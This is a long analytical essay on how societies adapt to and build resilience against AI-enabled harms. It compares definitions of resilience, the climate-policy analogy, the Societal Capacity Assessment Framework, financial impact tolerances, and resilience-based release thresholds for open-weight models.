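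The formula also leaves out how its parts affect one another. An email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker whose success rate has halved may send twice as many. Or the attacker may give up, in which case the defence works as avoidance too. Conversely, Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate may attract more attackers. Remedy can improve defence as well. American law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell observe that this gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

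The loss per harm is also ambiguous. If an insurer repays $1,500 of a $5,000 theft, the victim has lost $3,500, but the thief still has $5,000 and other customers cover the $1,500 through their premiums. Spreading a loss this way can do real good, since a sum that would ruin one family is a small cost when many share it. But it doesn't recover the money, so estimates of harm across a society should distinguish losses that were shared from losses that were recovered.

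Adaptation is how much certain measures reduce harm, compared with not having them, at the same level of capability. A society's safety depends on how much harm remains and how much it will tolerate. If a regulator accepts losses of up to $100,000, a country that has reduced its losses to $280,000 has adapted well but is still not safe. A country where criminals have little to steal may be under the limit without having adapted at all.

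Expert opinion about AI risk has the same pattern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts expected every risk to be less severe if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks fell by nine percentage points, but only to 12 per cent, and the estimated chance by 2030 was at least 5 per cent for every risk. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and the assumed efforts include work on models as well as adaptation.

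### The adaptation cycle

Because capabilities keep changing, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses risks, does the same for possible responses, then implements the chosen responses and measures whether they work. Afterwards, it scales up, changes or drops each response and starts again. They call the capacity to carry out this cycle "resilience".

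Information for the first step can come from reports of large training runs before a model exists and from tests before its release. Usage statistics show where people are using the model, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Early warning is most useful when someone acts on it. The paper gives the example of a programme by two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software weaknesses had spread widely.

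In the second step, researchers use models, controlled trials or natural experiments to compare possible measures by their cost and their effect on beneficial activity. Good ideas tend to stall at the third step, because people have to know about the problem, institutions need money and technical skill, and several countries may have to act together. For example, societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

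The speed of the cycle matters as much as the quality of each measure. Suppose that one round takes two years and that attempts double every year. Each round then involves four times as many attempts as the last, so measures that leave 28 per cent of the harm would leave losses at 112 per cent of their previous level. To keep losses level, the society would have to cut the harm per attempt by a further 75 per cent every two years, presumably after it had already used the easiest measures. Some damage also gets harder to repair with time. The paper gives the example of job losses large enough to cause political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

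### The climate analogy

Much of this vocabulary comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means coping with the warming that happens anyway, for example by building flood defences or planting different crops. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares emission cuts to safeguards on models, and flood defences to measures in society.

In both fields, neither mitigation nor adaptation is enough alone. *Power Couple?* (2026), an economics paper on AI and renewable energy, summarises the climate literature as finding that adaptation is unavoidable in the near term but that, without mitigation, warming can outstrip the capacity to adapt. The fivefold rise in phishing attempts can likewise outstrip the capacity of the bank's customers to adapt. The danger in both fields also comes from many separate decisions. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation*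 (2024) finds climate change a better comparison for the spread of AI than the nuclear bomb, because self-interested actors gradually add to a common risk.

Economists also treat adaptation and mitigation as partial substitutes, meaning that cheaper adaptation makes each further emission cut less valuable. The phishing filter was likewise worth much less once scanners caught most of the emails. *Power Couple?* notes that this relationship is behind the worry that adaptation will weaken the will to cut emissions. Bernardi and colleagues warn against using their own argument to weaken mitigation.

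Climate researchers have terms for what the formula leaves out. The IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary by the United Nations panel on climate science, defines an "adaptation gap" as the difference between the adaptation a society has carried out and the goal it has set. The country with $280,000 of losses and a limit of $100,000 has such a gap. The glossary also distinguishes soft limits, where options may exist but are not currently available, from hard limits, where no adaptive action can avoid an intolerable risk. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported the panel's finding that certain tropical, coastal, polar and mountain ecosystems have already reached hard limits. Adaptation to phishing probably faces only soft limits, but it is much less clear that adaptation can be enough for the worst versions of losing control to AI.

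The comparison with flood defences fails when someone is trying to cause the harm, because an attacker looks for the weakest point. Murray and colleagues describe attackers, defenders and police as constantly reacting to one another, so that risk models need continual revision. Unlike a sea wall, a spam filter may become less effective simply because criminals have studied it.

AI also changes faster than the climate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that its development involves more diverse actors and more immediate competition. *The Case for AI Adaptation*, a forum post, borrows the climate term to discuss the economic and political disruption that even well-behaved AI might bring. One commenter on the post argues that societies could adjust if AI took 50 years to go from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating all of them, but that probably no welfare system could cope if it took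 three. Bernardi and colleagues think that AI's part in a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the mechanisms of climate change or smoking, which makes it harder to know what to adapt to.

Restricting an AI capability can get in the way of adaptation, which cutting carbon emissions rarely does. Defenders may need the same capability that the restriction would keep from spreading. For example, the ability to find weaknesses in a program helps both people who want to patch it and people who want to break in. Building a sea wall, by contrast, doesn't require carbon dioxide, even if the builders emit some.

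### Measures that are hard to classify

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more later. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this to give society more time to adapt. But staged release changes who has the capability and when, so it isn't adaptation by their definition. If nobody uses the extra time to improve a filter or patch a server, harm at any given level of diffusion stays the same.

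Human oversight requirements are harder to classify. The paper lists them under defence against loss of control, but the initial harm in that case is AI making high-stakes decisions alone. Requiring a person to approve each decision rules out that kind of use, which sounds more like avoidance. The classification doesn't affect the formula's result, because halving the number of uses has the same effect as halving the chance of harm. Whether the person checks each decision matters more. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), and the requirement changes little beyond the paperwork if an official approves everything.

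The same list of defences includes investing heavily in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people can't supervise them effectively. Most researchers would call this alignment. It fits the definition of adaptation in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* because it changes what a system tends to do without changing what it is able to do. The paper also says that adaptive measures "tend to" take effect outside the model, and alignment is an exception because it changes the model itself.

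Content provenance, meaning a record of where a picture, recording or text came from, can be either an adaptation or a capability intervention. A camera that signs each photograph as it takes it is an adaptation, because it works outside the AI model. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words. Anderljung and Hazell class watermarks as capability interventions, but say they are valuable because they make later measures work better. A watermark prevents harm only if a social media platform looks for it and then labels or removes the content.

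In practice, it is more useful to ask whether a measure still protects people when the attacker switches to another model. If the point of adaptation is to prepare for a world with many developers, a measure that fails this test is not enough on its own, whatever its label. Staged release stops helping once a competitor publishes an equally capable model. A watermark doesn't help against a forger whose model doesn't add one, and a second model may be able to remove a text watermark by paraphrasing. A law on human approval still binds the hospitals and ministries it covers, whichever system they buy. The signing camera also passes the test, because a newspaper can use it to show that its own photograph is genuine without knowing how somebody else made a fake.

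## Resilience: what a society must be able to do, and how it is measured

Call-backs, backup generators and cameras that sign their images protect against particular harms. Resilience is a more general ability, but writers on AI disagree about what it involves. Some mean getting through a shock and others mean learning from it, and a society can do one well without the other.

### Three definitions

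In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues say a resilient society can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms AI brings. Resisting means making a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. Absorbing means keeping critical functions going during the shock, recovering means restoring normal function afterwards, and adapting means changing so that the next shock does less damage. A hospital that expects AI-assisted hacking could ask staff for a second proof of identity at login (resist), disconnect infected computers and keep working on backup machines (absorb), rebuild its records from offline copies (recover) and report the attack to a body that can warn other hospitals (adapt).

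Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to carry out the adaptation cycle, and they note that this is only one of the word's standard meanings. By their definition, resilience is the ability to acquire defences rather than the defences themselves. Suppose one country's parliament ordered banks to make call-backs after a scandal, then closed the office that studied fraud. A second country has no call-backs, but it has a well-staffed office that could order them within a month. The first country will lose less money this year, but the second is more resilient in this sense and will probably cope better when criminals find a way round call-backs.

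*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) divides resilience into three parts that someone could try to measure. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as poverty or a weak health service, that make a society more susceptible to a risk. Coping capacity consists of the resources and systems for responding to a shock and recovering immediately afterwards. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce or prepare for risks over the medium to long term. Research on disasters often adds transformative capacity, the ability to change a system fundamentally rather than adjust it. Gandhi and colleagues include this in adaptive capacity for now.

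They concede that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for instance, is a background condition, but it also limits the response to an emergency. They considered separating the two more cleanly by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but decided this would be too hard to put into practice.

The same measures fall into different categories under the three definitions. The entries for Bernardi and colleagues use their three kinds of adaptation and their definition of resilience.

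| Measure | Bengio and colleagues | Gandhi and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Resist | Adaptive capacity | Avoidance |
| Stockpiling vaccines and medicines | Recover | Coping capacity | Remedy |
| Patching software | Resist | Coping capacity | Defence |
| Reporting cyber incidents | Adapt | Coping capacity | Part of resilience itself |

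The two schemes classify some of the same measures differently, which affects comparisons. If a country spent its whole budget on patching and incident reports, this would count as an improvement in coping but not in adaptive capacity under Gandhi and colleagues' scheme, and as an improvement in adapting under Bengio and colleagues' scheme. Readers therefore need to know which scheme was used to interpret a statement that a country "has low adaptive capacity".

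### Returning to a former state or persisting through change

A deeper disagreement goes back to ecology. According to Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, the idea that critical systems should be resilient comes from an article by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and has since become prominent in fields such as public health and infrastructure protection. That article, *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), separated two properties that ecologists had been confusing. Stability is a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships between its parts.

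An invented example shows how stability and resilience can differ. A northern and a southern lake each hold 1,000 tonnes of fish. In the northern lake, a stock that falls to 900 tonnes recovers within a year, but one that falls below 800 dies out. In the southern lake, recovery takes five years, but the stock can recover from any level above 200 tonnes. The northern lake is more stable and the southern lake more resilient. An inspector who had seen only small disturbances would prefer the northern lake, but if a disease killed 300 tonnes of fish in each lake, only the southern stock would recover.

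Holling called the range of conditions from which a system returns its "domain of attraction". If a system leaves that range, it may settle into a different state and stay there. Before 1930, fishing fleets took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish from the Great Lakes for long periods, with little indication from the catches of how close the populations were to collapse. The populations then collapsed suddenly, and although the fleets fished less afterwards, none of the populations showed any sign of returning to its former level.

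Holling's main example of a system that is unstable but resilient is a forest in eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees, is normally very rare there, but it had broken out six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. When a mature forest has a run of dry years, the budworm multiplies and kills the older firs. This gives the spruce and birch room to grow, and then the budworm population collapses. He argued that these wide fluctuations in population are the reason the whole community persists.

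The distinction matters for AI because "recovering", in Bengio and colleagues' sense, is close to what Holling called stability. Suppose criminals use a cloned voice to defeat a bank's voice-recognition system. If the bank restores the system within an hour, it scores very well on speed of return but remains vulnerable to the same fraud. If it drops voice recognition instead, it never returns to its former state, but its customers can still move money safely. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge a similar tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may require a different one.

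Holling's definition is harder to apply to people, however. The forest persists because many of its trees die, and nobody considers those deaths a problem. A payment system could also persist while the same elderly customers lose their savings every few years. Persistence is also not good in itself, since the budworm persists and a criminal gang may too. Anyone who applies the definition to a society has to say what should persist and who should be no worse off.

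### A society that recovers from fraud every month

Recovery time alone is a poor measure of resilience because it leaves out how often disruptions occur and how severe they are. Suppose a wave of AI-enabled fraud hits a country every month, and each time the banks suspend 20 per cent of transfers for three days before resuming normal service. Over a year the country loses 12 × 3 × 0.2 = 7.2 days' worth of transfers. A neighbouring country has only one wave a year, but it stops 40 per cent of transfers for 15 days, so that country loses 15 × 0.4 = 6 days' worth. The neighbour loses less even though it takes five times as long to recover.

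By Bengio and colleagues' definition, the country with monthly fraud is good at absorbing and recovering but seems bad at resisting and adapting. Gandhi and colleagues would probably find high coping capacity and low adaptive capacity. In Holling's terms, the payment system is stable and, at least to fraud on this scale, resilient. Bernardi and colleagues would need to know whether the banks are learning anything.

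Monthly losses alone don't show whether a country is adapting. If the number of attempts and the losses both stay the same, it isn't. But if the number of attempts doubles every month while losses stay the same, the country is halving the harm per attempt every month, which is very fast adaptation. To tell these situations apart, somebody has to count failed attempts, which victims' reports don't include.

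Budworm outbreaks help to maintain the forest because each one changes which trees grow. Repeated fraud could have a similar effect if each wave led banks to replace a weak procedure, but not if they only refund the victims and reopen the same service.

### A society that stops trusting recordings

In another country, people have seen so many fakes that they no longer believe any recording. In Bernardi and colleagues' election case, the initial harm is voters' false beliefs. General distrust therefore counts as a successful defence against that harm, because a fake speech can't mislead someone who ignores all recorded speeches. But Bernardi and colleagues also include the liar's dividend among the later impacts, and general distrust increases it.

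Suppose that 1,000 recordings of politicians circulate before an election and 50 of them are fake. Voters who believe every recording are misled 50 times, while voters who believe none disregard 950 genuine recordings. Believing none is better only if believing a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine recording. If cameras have signed 600 of the genuine recordings and voters trust only those, they disregard 350, and the ratio falls to seven. Distrust also does harm that these ratios leave out, because a politician who knows that nobody believes recordings has less reason to behave well.

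So this society has adapted to fakes, but the adaptation has harmed it. Whether it is better off overall depends largely on whether something else can provide the evidence that recordings used to provide. A bank clerk who stops trusting voices loses little, because calling the customer back is a better check anyway, but a voter has no check that is as easy.

Holling's definition is useful here if the relationship we choose is the public's ability to find out what politicians said and did. The habit of believing recordings has gone, but it was only a means to that end. If people can still find out from witnesses, documents and signed recordings, the society has persisted through a change. Otherwise, it is more like a Great Lake without its sturgeon. The distrust could also be hard to reverse, because people who doubt all recordings will doubt a recorded demonstration that some are reliable.

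Gandhi and colleagues suggest AI literacy as an indicator of adaptive capacity, but this case also shows how easily someone could measure the wrong thing. If a survey measured literacy by asking whether people doubt what they see and hear, this country would get a perfect score. A better test would show people a mix of real and fake recordings and count how often they believe the fake ones or reject the real ones.

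### Detection

None of the three definitions treats detection as a main ability. Bengio and colleagues put disease-detection networks under absorbing and incident reports under adapting, Gandhi and colleagues put surveillance under coping capacity, and Bernardi and colleagues make detection part of the first step of their cycle. Detection is worth treating separately because the other abilities depend on it, and because a society with excellent hospitals, banks and courts may still fail to notice that something is wrong.

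Incident reports are the most direct source of information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers have signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which, according to Bengio and colleagues, commits them to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Governments also have to use such reports, but Gandhi and colleagues found no documented government use of AI incident databases in Australia. And an incident is reported only if somebody recognises it, which is likely when a chatbot gives dangerous advice but not when a thousand employers each hire one fewer trainee.

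Monitoring how people use AI can give earlier warning. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregate statistics, and that application providers give AI agents identifiers and log the agents' actions. Researchers could also study how a representative sample of people uses a system. Several companies have begun to release usage data, but the data largely omit open-weight models run on private computers.

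Diffuse harms are harder to detect because each case looks ordinary. Suppose a region normally has 1,000 cases of telephone fraud a month, and chance alone usually moves this number up or down by as much as about 60. If AI adds 40 cases, the region's police won't notice. If 25 such regions combine their figures, the normal total is 25,000 and chance usually moves it by only about 300, so the extra 1,000 cases stand out. Sharing data can therefore reveal a harm that nobody could detect from their own data alone.

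The combined figures still don't show that AI caused the increase. A recession might have led more people into crime, or a new website might have made fraud easier to report. Victims often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was cloned. Watermarks and detection tools, which Bernardi and colleagues suggest, could sometimes help trace where people have used AI. Researchers could also compare places that gained access to a tool at different times, though widely used AI products tend to reach most places at about the same time.

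For some decisions, the cause of a harm hardly matters. If telephone fraud is rising, a bank should introduce call-backs whether the callers are people or AI systems. But a court deciding whether a developer should pay damages needs to know the cause, and so does a government considering a restriction on voice-cloning models.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues have gone furthest in trying to measure the resilience of a whole society. They borrowed their method from research on natural disasters and infrastructure, where planners often have to judge preparedness before they have any data from a disaster. The assessor chooses indicators that can be measured now and should be related to how well the society will do later.

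The assessor first defines the outcome, such as resilience to cyberattacks that use advanced AI. The outcome has to be fairly specific, because a country that is ready for hackers can still be unprepared for an epidemic. The assessor then chooses the underlying capacities that should produce it. In this framework they are vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, none of which is directly observable.

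The assessor then selects indicators for each. To measure vulnerability to cyberattacks, Gandhi and colleagues propose the share of people who use the internet and the share of businesses that have had an incident. For coping capacity, they propose the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install patches. For adaptive capacity, they propose the supply of future specialists and the rules that protect critical infrastructure. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires for officials, the judgement of outside experts or a mixture.

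Finally, the assessor may combine the indicators into a score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues do not specify how to do this, but the choice of method can change the result. For example, one country might score 90 out of 100 for coping capacity, 90 for adaptive capacity and 20 for low vulnerability, while another scores 65 for all three. The first country ranks higher if we average the scores (67 to 65), but lower if we judge each country by its weakest score (20 to 65).

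Strength in one area often doesn't make up for weakness in another, so averaging their scores can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. An average of the scores for airports, roads and railways would have hidden the problem.

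### What the Australian trial found

Gandhi and colleagues tried a prototype on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The exercise was exploratory, so they did not attempt an overall score. Their main difficulty was that they had no baseline. They had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

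The individual figures are often hard to interpret. Australia ranked second in the world for oversight of risky biological research on one international index, but it scored only 50 per cent and did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Its high rank reflects other countries' low scores more than Australia's safety. In cybersecurity, one index put Australia in its top tier, but only 15 per cent of government entities met the required standards, according to government figures for 2024. One of these measures is probably a much better guide to what would happen in an attack, but the framework has no rule for deciding which.

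Detection problems also affect the indicators. About 30 per cent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees reported a cyberattack, compared with about 20 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Gandhi and colleagues list this under vulnerability. The higher rate may mean that criminals attack Australian businesses more often, or that Australian businesses are better at noticing attacks, which would be a strength.

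Some of the evidence was thin. The number of software developers on GitHub, 1.8 million, was used as an estimate of the number of security professionals, although most programmers are not security specialists. One source on training for chemical and biological emergencies was a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had held training in the previous year. The entry on Australia's plan for such emergencies includes a grade of B-minus from "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's language model.

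The trial identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, DNA screening and better security in government. These are sensible suggestions, but an expert could have made most of them without the framework. The stronger claim, that countries with better scores would suffer less harm from AI, remains untested. Testing it would require scoring several countries, waiting for a comparable shock and seeing whether the high scorers suffered less harm. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies and also leaves the link between scores and real incidents to future research.

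Bengio and colleagues also present results from a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These opinions help show where people are worried, but people may be confident because their country has not been attacked yet.

### Impact tolerances in finance

Financial regulators use a more demanding method. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes British rules that require a financial firm to identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the greatest tolerable disruption. The firm must then map the people, technology and suppliers that each service depends on, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If a bank sets a tolerance of four hours for payments but takes six to restore them in a rehearsal,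 it has failed, whatever its average score on other measures.

This provides the missing baseline, because the firm must commit to a number before the test. It also shifts attention from the model to the service. Shelby argues that most rules on trustworthy AI concern whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, while operational resilience is about whether the service survives when the system fails. A bank could have an excellent model and still be in trouble if the model's only supplier goes offline.

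A tolerance expressed only in hours misses a common way for AI to fail, which Shelby calls silent degradation. Suppose a lender starts serving a new group of customers whose finances differ from those of the people in the model's training data. The model continues to score every application on time, but its scores get steadily less accurate. No outage occurs, so the lender never exceeds its four-hour tolerance. Shelby therefore wants tolerances to also set a level of error at which the firm treats the service as having failed.

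The firm could, for example, test the model each day on 500 cases with known answers. If the model normally gets ten wrong, the firm might switch to another method when it gets 25 wrong. This would often reveal that a supplier had changed the model without warning. It wouldn't reveal the lender's problem, because the model is the same and the old test cases don't resemble the new customers. To detect that, the lender has to monitor changes in the applications it receives, or check its predictions against what borrowers repay, which takes much longer.

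Shelby also sorts AI systems by how easily a firm could manage without them. Some have a substitute, such as another company's model, and others have a reduced alternative, such as staff who can do the work more slowly. The most dangerous are important systems with no alternative. A bank with a chatbot and a well-staffed call centre is reasonably prepared for the chatbot to fail, but if it dismisses most of the staff because the chatbot answers most questions, its written backup plan will no longer work. Shelby does not count a backup that exists only on paper as a control, so firms have to keep the necessary staff and rehearse the plan.

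The British duty to set and test tolerances is already in force, but Shelby's extension to AI is a proposal. Shelby applies it to three invented examples rather than to real firms, and acknowledges that errors are much harder to monitor when a firm uses a model through an outside company's service.

### Whether a society could set a tolerance

A government could use the same method for particular services. It could decide how long a city may go without emergency calls, electricity or card payments, and require the operators to rehearse. It could also set tolerances for the amount of harm, such as that no more than one household in 10,000 should lose over a month's income to fraud in any year. Unlike a limit on total losses, this rule would show whether the harm was falling heavily on a few people. It would also apply to the country with monthly fraud, whose banks always reopen within three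 days.

Tolerances for separate services don't add up to a tolerance for society, though. Suppose ten banks use the same AI provider, and each plans to switch to the same backup provider if the first one fails. Each bank tests the switch on a different day and succeeds. But the backup only has spare capacity for three banks, so if the first provider fails and all ten try to switch at once, seven are left without a service.

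Failures of this kind already happen with ordinary software. Gandhi and colleagues recall that in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications at the same time, costing more than a billion Australian dollars. Shelby compares dependence on a few AI models to a monoculture, and notes that no single firm can see how many others share its weakness. Britain has a regime for supervising suppliers on which the whole financial sector depends, but a financial supervisor would not necessarily know that the police and hospitals use the same supplier.

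Holling describes an experiment with mites that supports the worry about monocultures. When predatory mites and their prey could move freely around a small enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters added barriers, both populations persisted, because a local extinction no longer spread everywhere and survivors from elsewhere could move back in. Using several AI providers, or keeping some older systems, might protect an economy in a similar way, but it would mean running systems that seem redundant in a normal year.

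Rehearsal is also harder for a society than for a firm. A bank can switch off its chatbot on a Sunday, but a government can't cut off a country's electricity for a week to test how people cope. It can run drills in one city or simulate the rest, but then the result depends on the simulation. Setting a tolerance also raises a political problem, because the officials who choose it may not bear the disruption themselves. Partly for this reason, Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to help decide which risks matter.

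Some harms don't fit the method. Nobody can say how many days the public should tolerate being unable to tell what its politicians have said, although a government could set a limit on how often people misjudge real and fake recordings in a test. A limit in hours or days on loss of control makes sense only if people can regain control, and in the worst case they can't.

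## Release thresholds that depend on a society's resilience

A bank that sets an impact tolerance decides in advance how much disruption it will accept. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights could set a similar limit, based on how much harm a society can absorb. Tse and colleagues build their framework for open-weight models on this idea. In their framework, the exposure a release creates depends on the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability, while societal resilience determines how much exposure is bearable. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more exposure than the society can bear. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one society but not another, or this year but not next.

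### What creates exposure and what absorbs it

The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the industry, the users, the law and any oversight. A company that hosts a model controls much of this environment. Once the weights are public, the same model may run in a hospital, at a bank and on a teenager's laptop without the developer knowing.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model itself. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on published tricks to well-resourced groups with as much computing power as a developer. An ordinary user may not need much skill, though, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download.

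Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without restrictions. For an open-weight model, this means the most a skilled attacker could get from it with further training, rather than what it does at release. Tse and colleagues focus particularly on bottleneck capabilities, which an attacker cannot succeed without.

Tse and colleagues use "societal resilience" to mean a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example through public education about misinformation, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory checks on DNA orders. Releasing a model openly can also add to resilience because defenders get the weights too, but it lowers overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers.

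Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement of all four dimensions and give no formula. A formula would need common units, and there is no obvious way to put a score on a hacking test and a country's supply of hospital beds on the same scale. But without a formula, two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

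The dimensions also overlap, so an assessor can count the same safeguard twice. Regulation belongs to the deployment environment, but a legal duty to check DNA orders is also one of the examples of resilience. Suppose a release would lead to 50 attacks without such a law, the law prevents eight, and the country can absorb 40. If the assessor counts the law once, the remaining 42 attacks exceed the country's capacity and the release fails. If the assessor also adds eight to that capacity, it rises to 48 and the release passes. Double counting like this is hard to spot in a holistic judgement.

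### Green, yellow and red zones

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone modifies the model for harmful purposes. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer releases the model in stages (as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3), gives access to vetted researchers, or hosts the model while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release because the model crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in an area such as biological or cyber attack.

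The yellow zone is difficult to handle when a model's weights are published, because identity checks, filters and monitoring all require control of the model. Tse and colleagues regard safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after publication, and report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Full publication therefore requires something close to a green rating.

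The zone descriptions don't mention resilience, which matters only through the earlier judgement. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues base the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This can conflict with the resilience test, because a model far behind the best closed models would get the lightest check even if it could do more damage than a country with weak defences can absorb.

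### Counting the defences that already exist

The idea of including society's defences in release decisions is older than the framework. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. Narayanan was one of its 25 authors, and it came out the month before his essay with Kapoor. The table shows the steps with the paper's two worked cases.

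| Step | Finding weaknesses in software automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one weakness | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
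| 3. Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for reporting weaknesses | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Real victims; non-experts can now make images of a chosen person |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Models help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models can run on a phone; acting against tailored models and distribution is feasible |
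| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep getting the best tools and pay to use them | Models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk is low in the first case and considerable in the second. The two cases involve the same loss of control over the weights, so the difference comes from what was possible before and what defenders can do, which steps 2, 3 and 5 cover.

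The first conclusion dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. The Hugging Face breach and Z.ai's claim to rival the best Western models in cybersecurity both came later, so the conclusion needs to be rechecked step by step before anyone relies on it.

Tse and colleagues set a limit on how much added risk is acceptable, which the six steps don't do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't decide a release by itself, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also leave out AI takeover.

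### What later assessments kept

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Three didn't discuss existing defences, and four gave no evidence of marginal risk. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but doesn't by itself show that open models make society less safe.

Later assessments have mostly adopted the comparison with other models. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them further for biology and hacking to find out what an attacker might achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company compared the results with existing open and closed models, and gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it couldn't intervene after publication. The comparison with available models and the test of how much more a determined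 attacker could extract are good versions of steps 2 and 4, but neither covers the defences an attacker would meet.

Company policies show the same pattern. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Of the passages they quote, only Microsoft's includes "societal and institutional factors" that affect whether a hazard leads to harm. Comparing two models takes less work than assessing a country, and a developer can do it in-house.

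According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that posed by closed models.

### One release in two countries

Suppose publishing a model's weights would lead to 40 serious attacks a year in each of two countries. The first country can handle 60 and the second only 15. The threshold would permit a release limited to the first country, but open weights would be available in both.

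One rule uses the weaker country's limit. Since 40 is more than 15, the developer holds the model back until it can reduce the number of attacks to 15 per country.

Another rule adds up the harm across countries and compares it with the benefits. An attack that a country can handle still has victims, so suppose each one costs $1 million and each attack beyond the country's capacity costs $10 million. The first country loses $40 million. The second loses $265 million, with $15 million from the attacks it can handle and $250 million from the other 25. Together they lose $305 million. If the model brings $400 million in benefits, this rule allows the release that the first rule forbids.

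Adding the two countries' capacities together makes sense only if the first country can use its spare capacity to help the second, for instance by lending it security teams. Together, the countries face 80 attacks and can handle 75, so the release narrowly fails. But if a safeguard cut the attacks to 35 per country, the release would pass with a total of 70, even if the second country got no help and was left with 20 attacks that it couldn't handle.

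More data wouldn't settle whether to protect the weaker country or to add up the harm. Suppose $350 million of the benefits go to the first country and $50 million to the second. The first is then $310 million better off and the second is $215 million worse off, which the summing rule counts as a gain of $95 million. The first country could pay the second $215 million and still be $95 million better off, but the rule doesn't require it to, and without the payment people in the second country bear losses so that people in the first can gain.

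The weaker-country rule prevents that but denies the first country $310 million. It would also get much stricter with more countries. The least prepared of nearly 200 might have almost no capacity, so the rule could block nearly every release. A compromise would cap the loss that any country may suffer and otherwise add up the effects across countries, or give extra weight to losses among poor people. Choosing the cap or the weights would still be an ethical decision. Tse and colleagues write of "the receiving society", in the singular, so their threshold needs a rule for handling multiple countries before anyone can apply it to a model whose weights the whole world can download.

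### Countries with less capacity to adapt

According to one argument about unequal resilience, much of the world is like the second country, because most developing countries will lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI by 2030. They will get the models anyway, since open and stolen weights cross borders. Better defences in the leading AI states therefore don't justify incautious releases by developers there.

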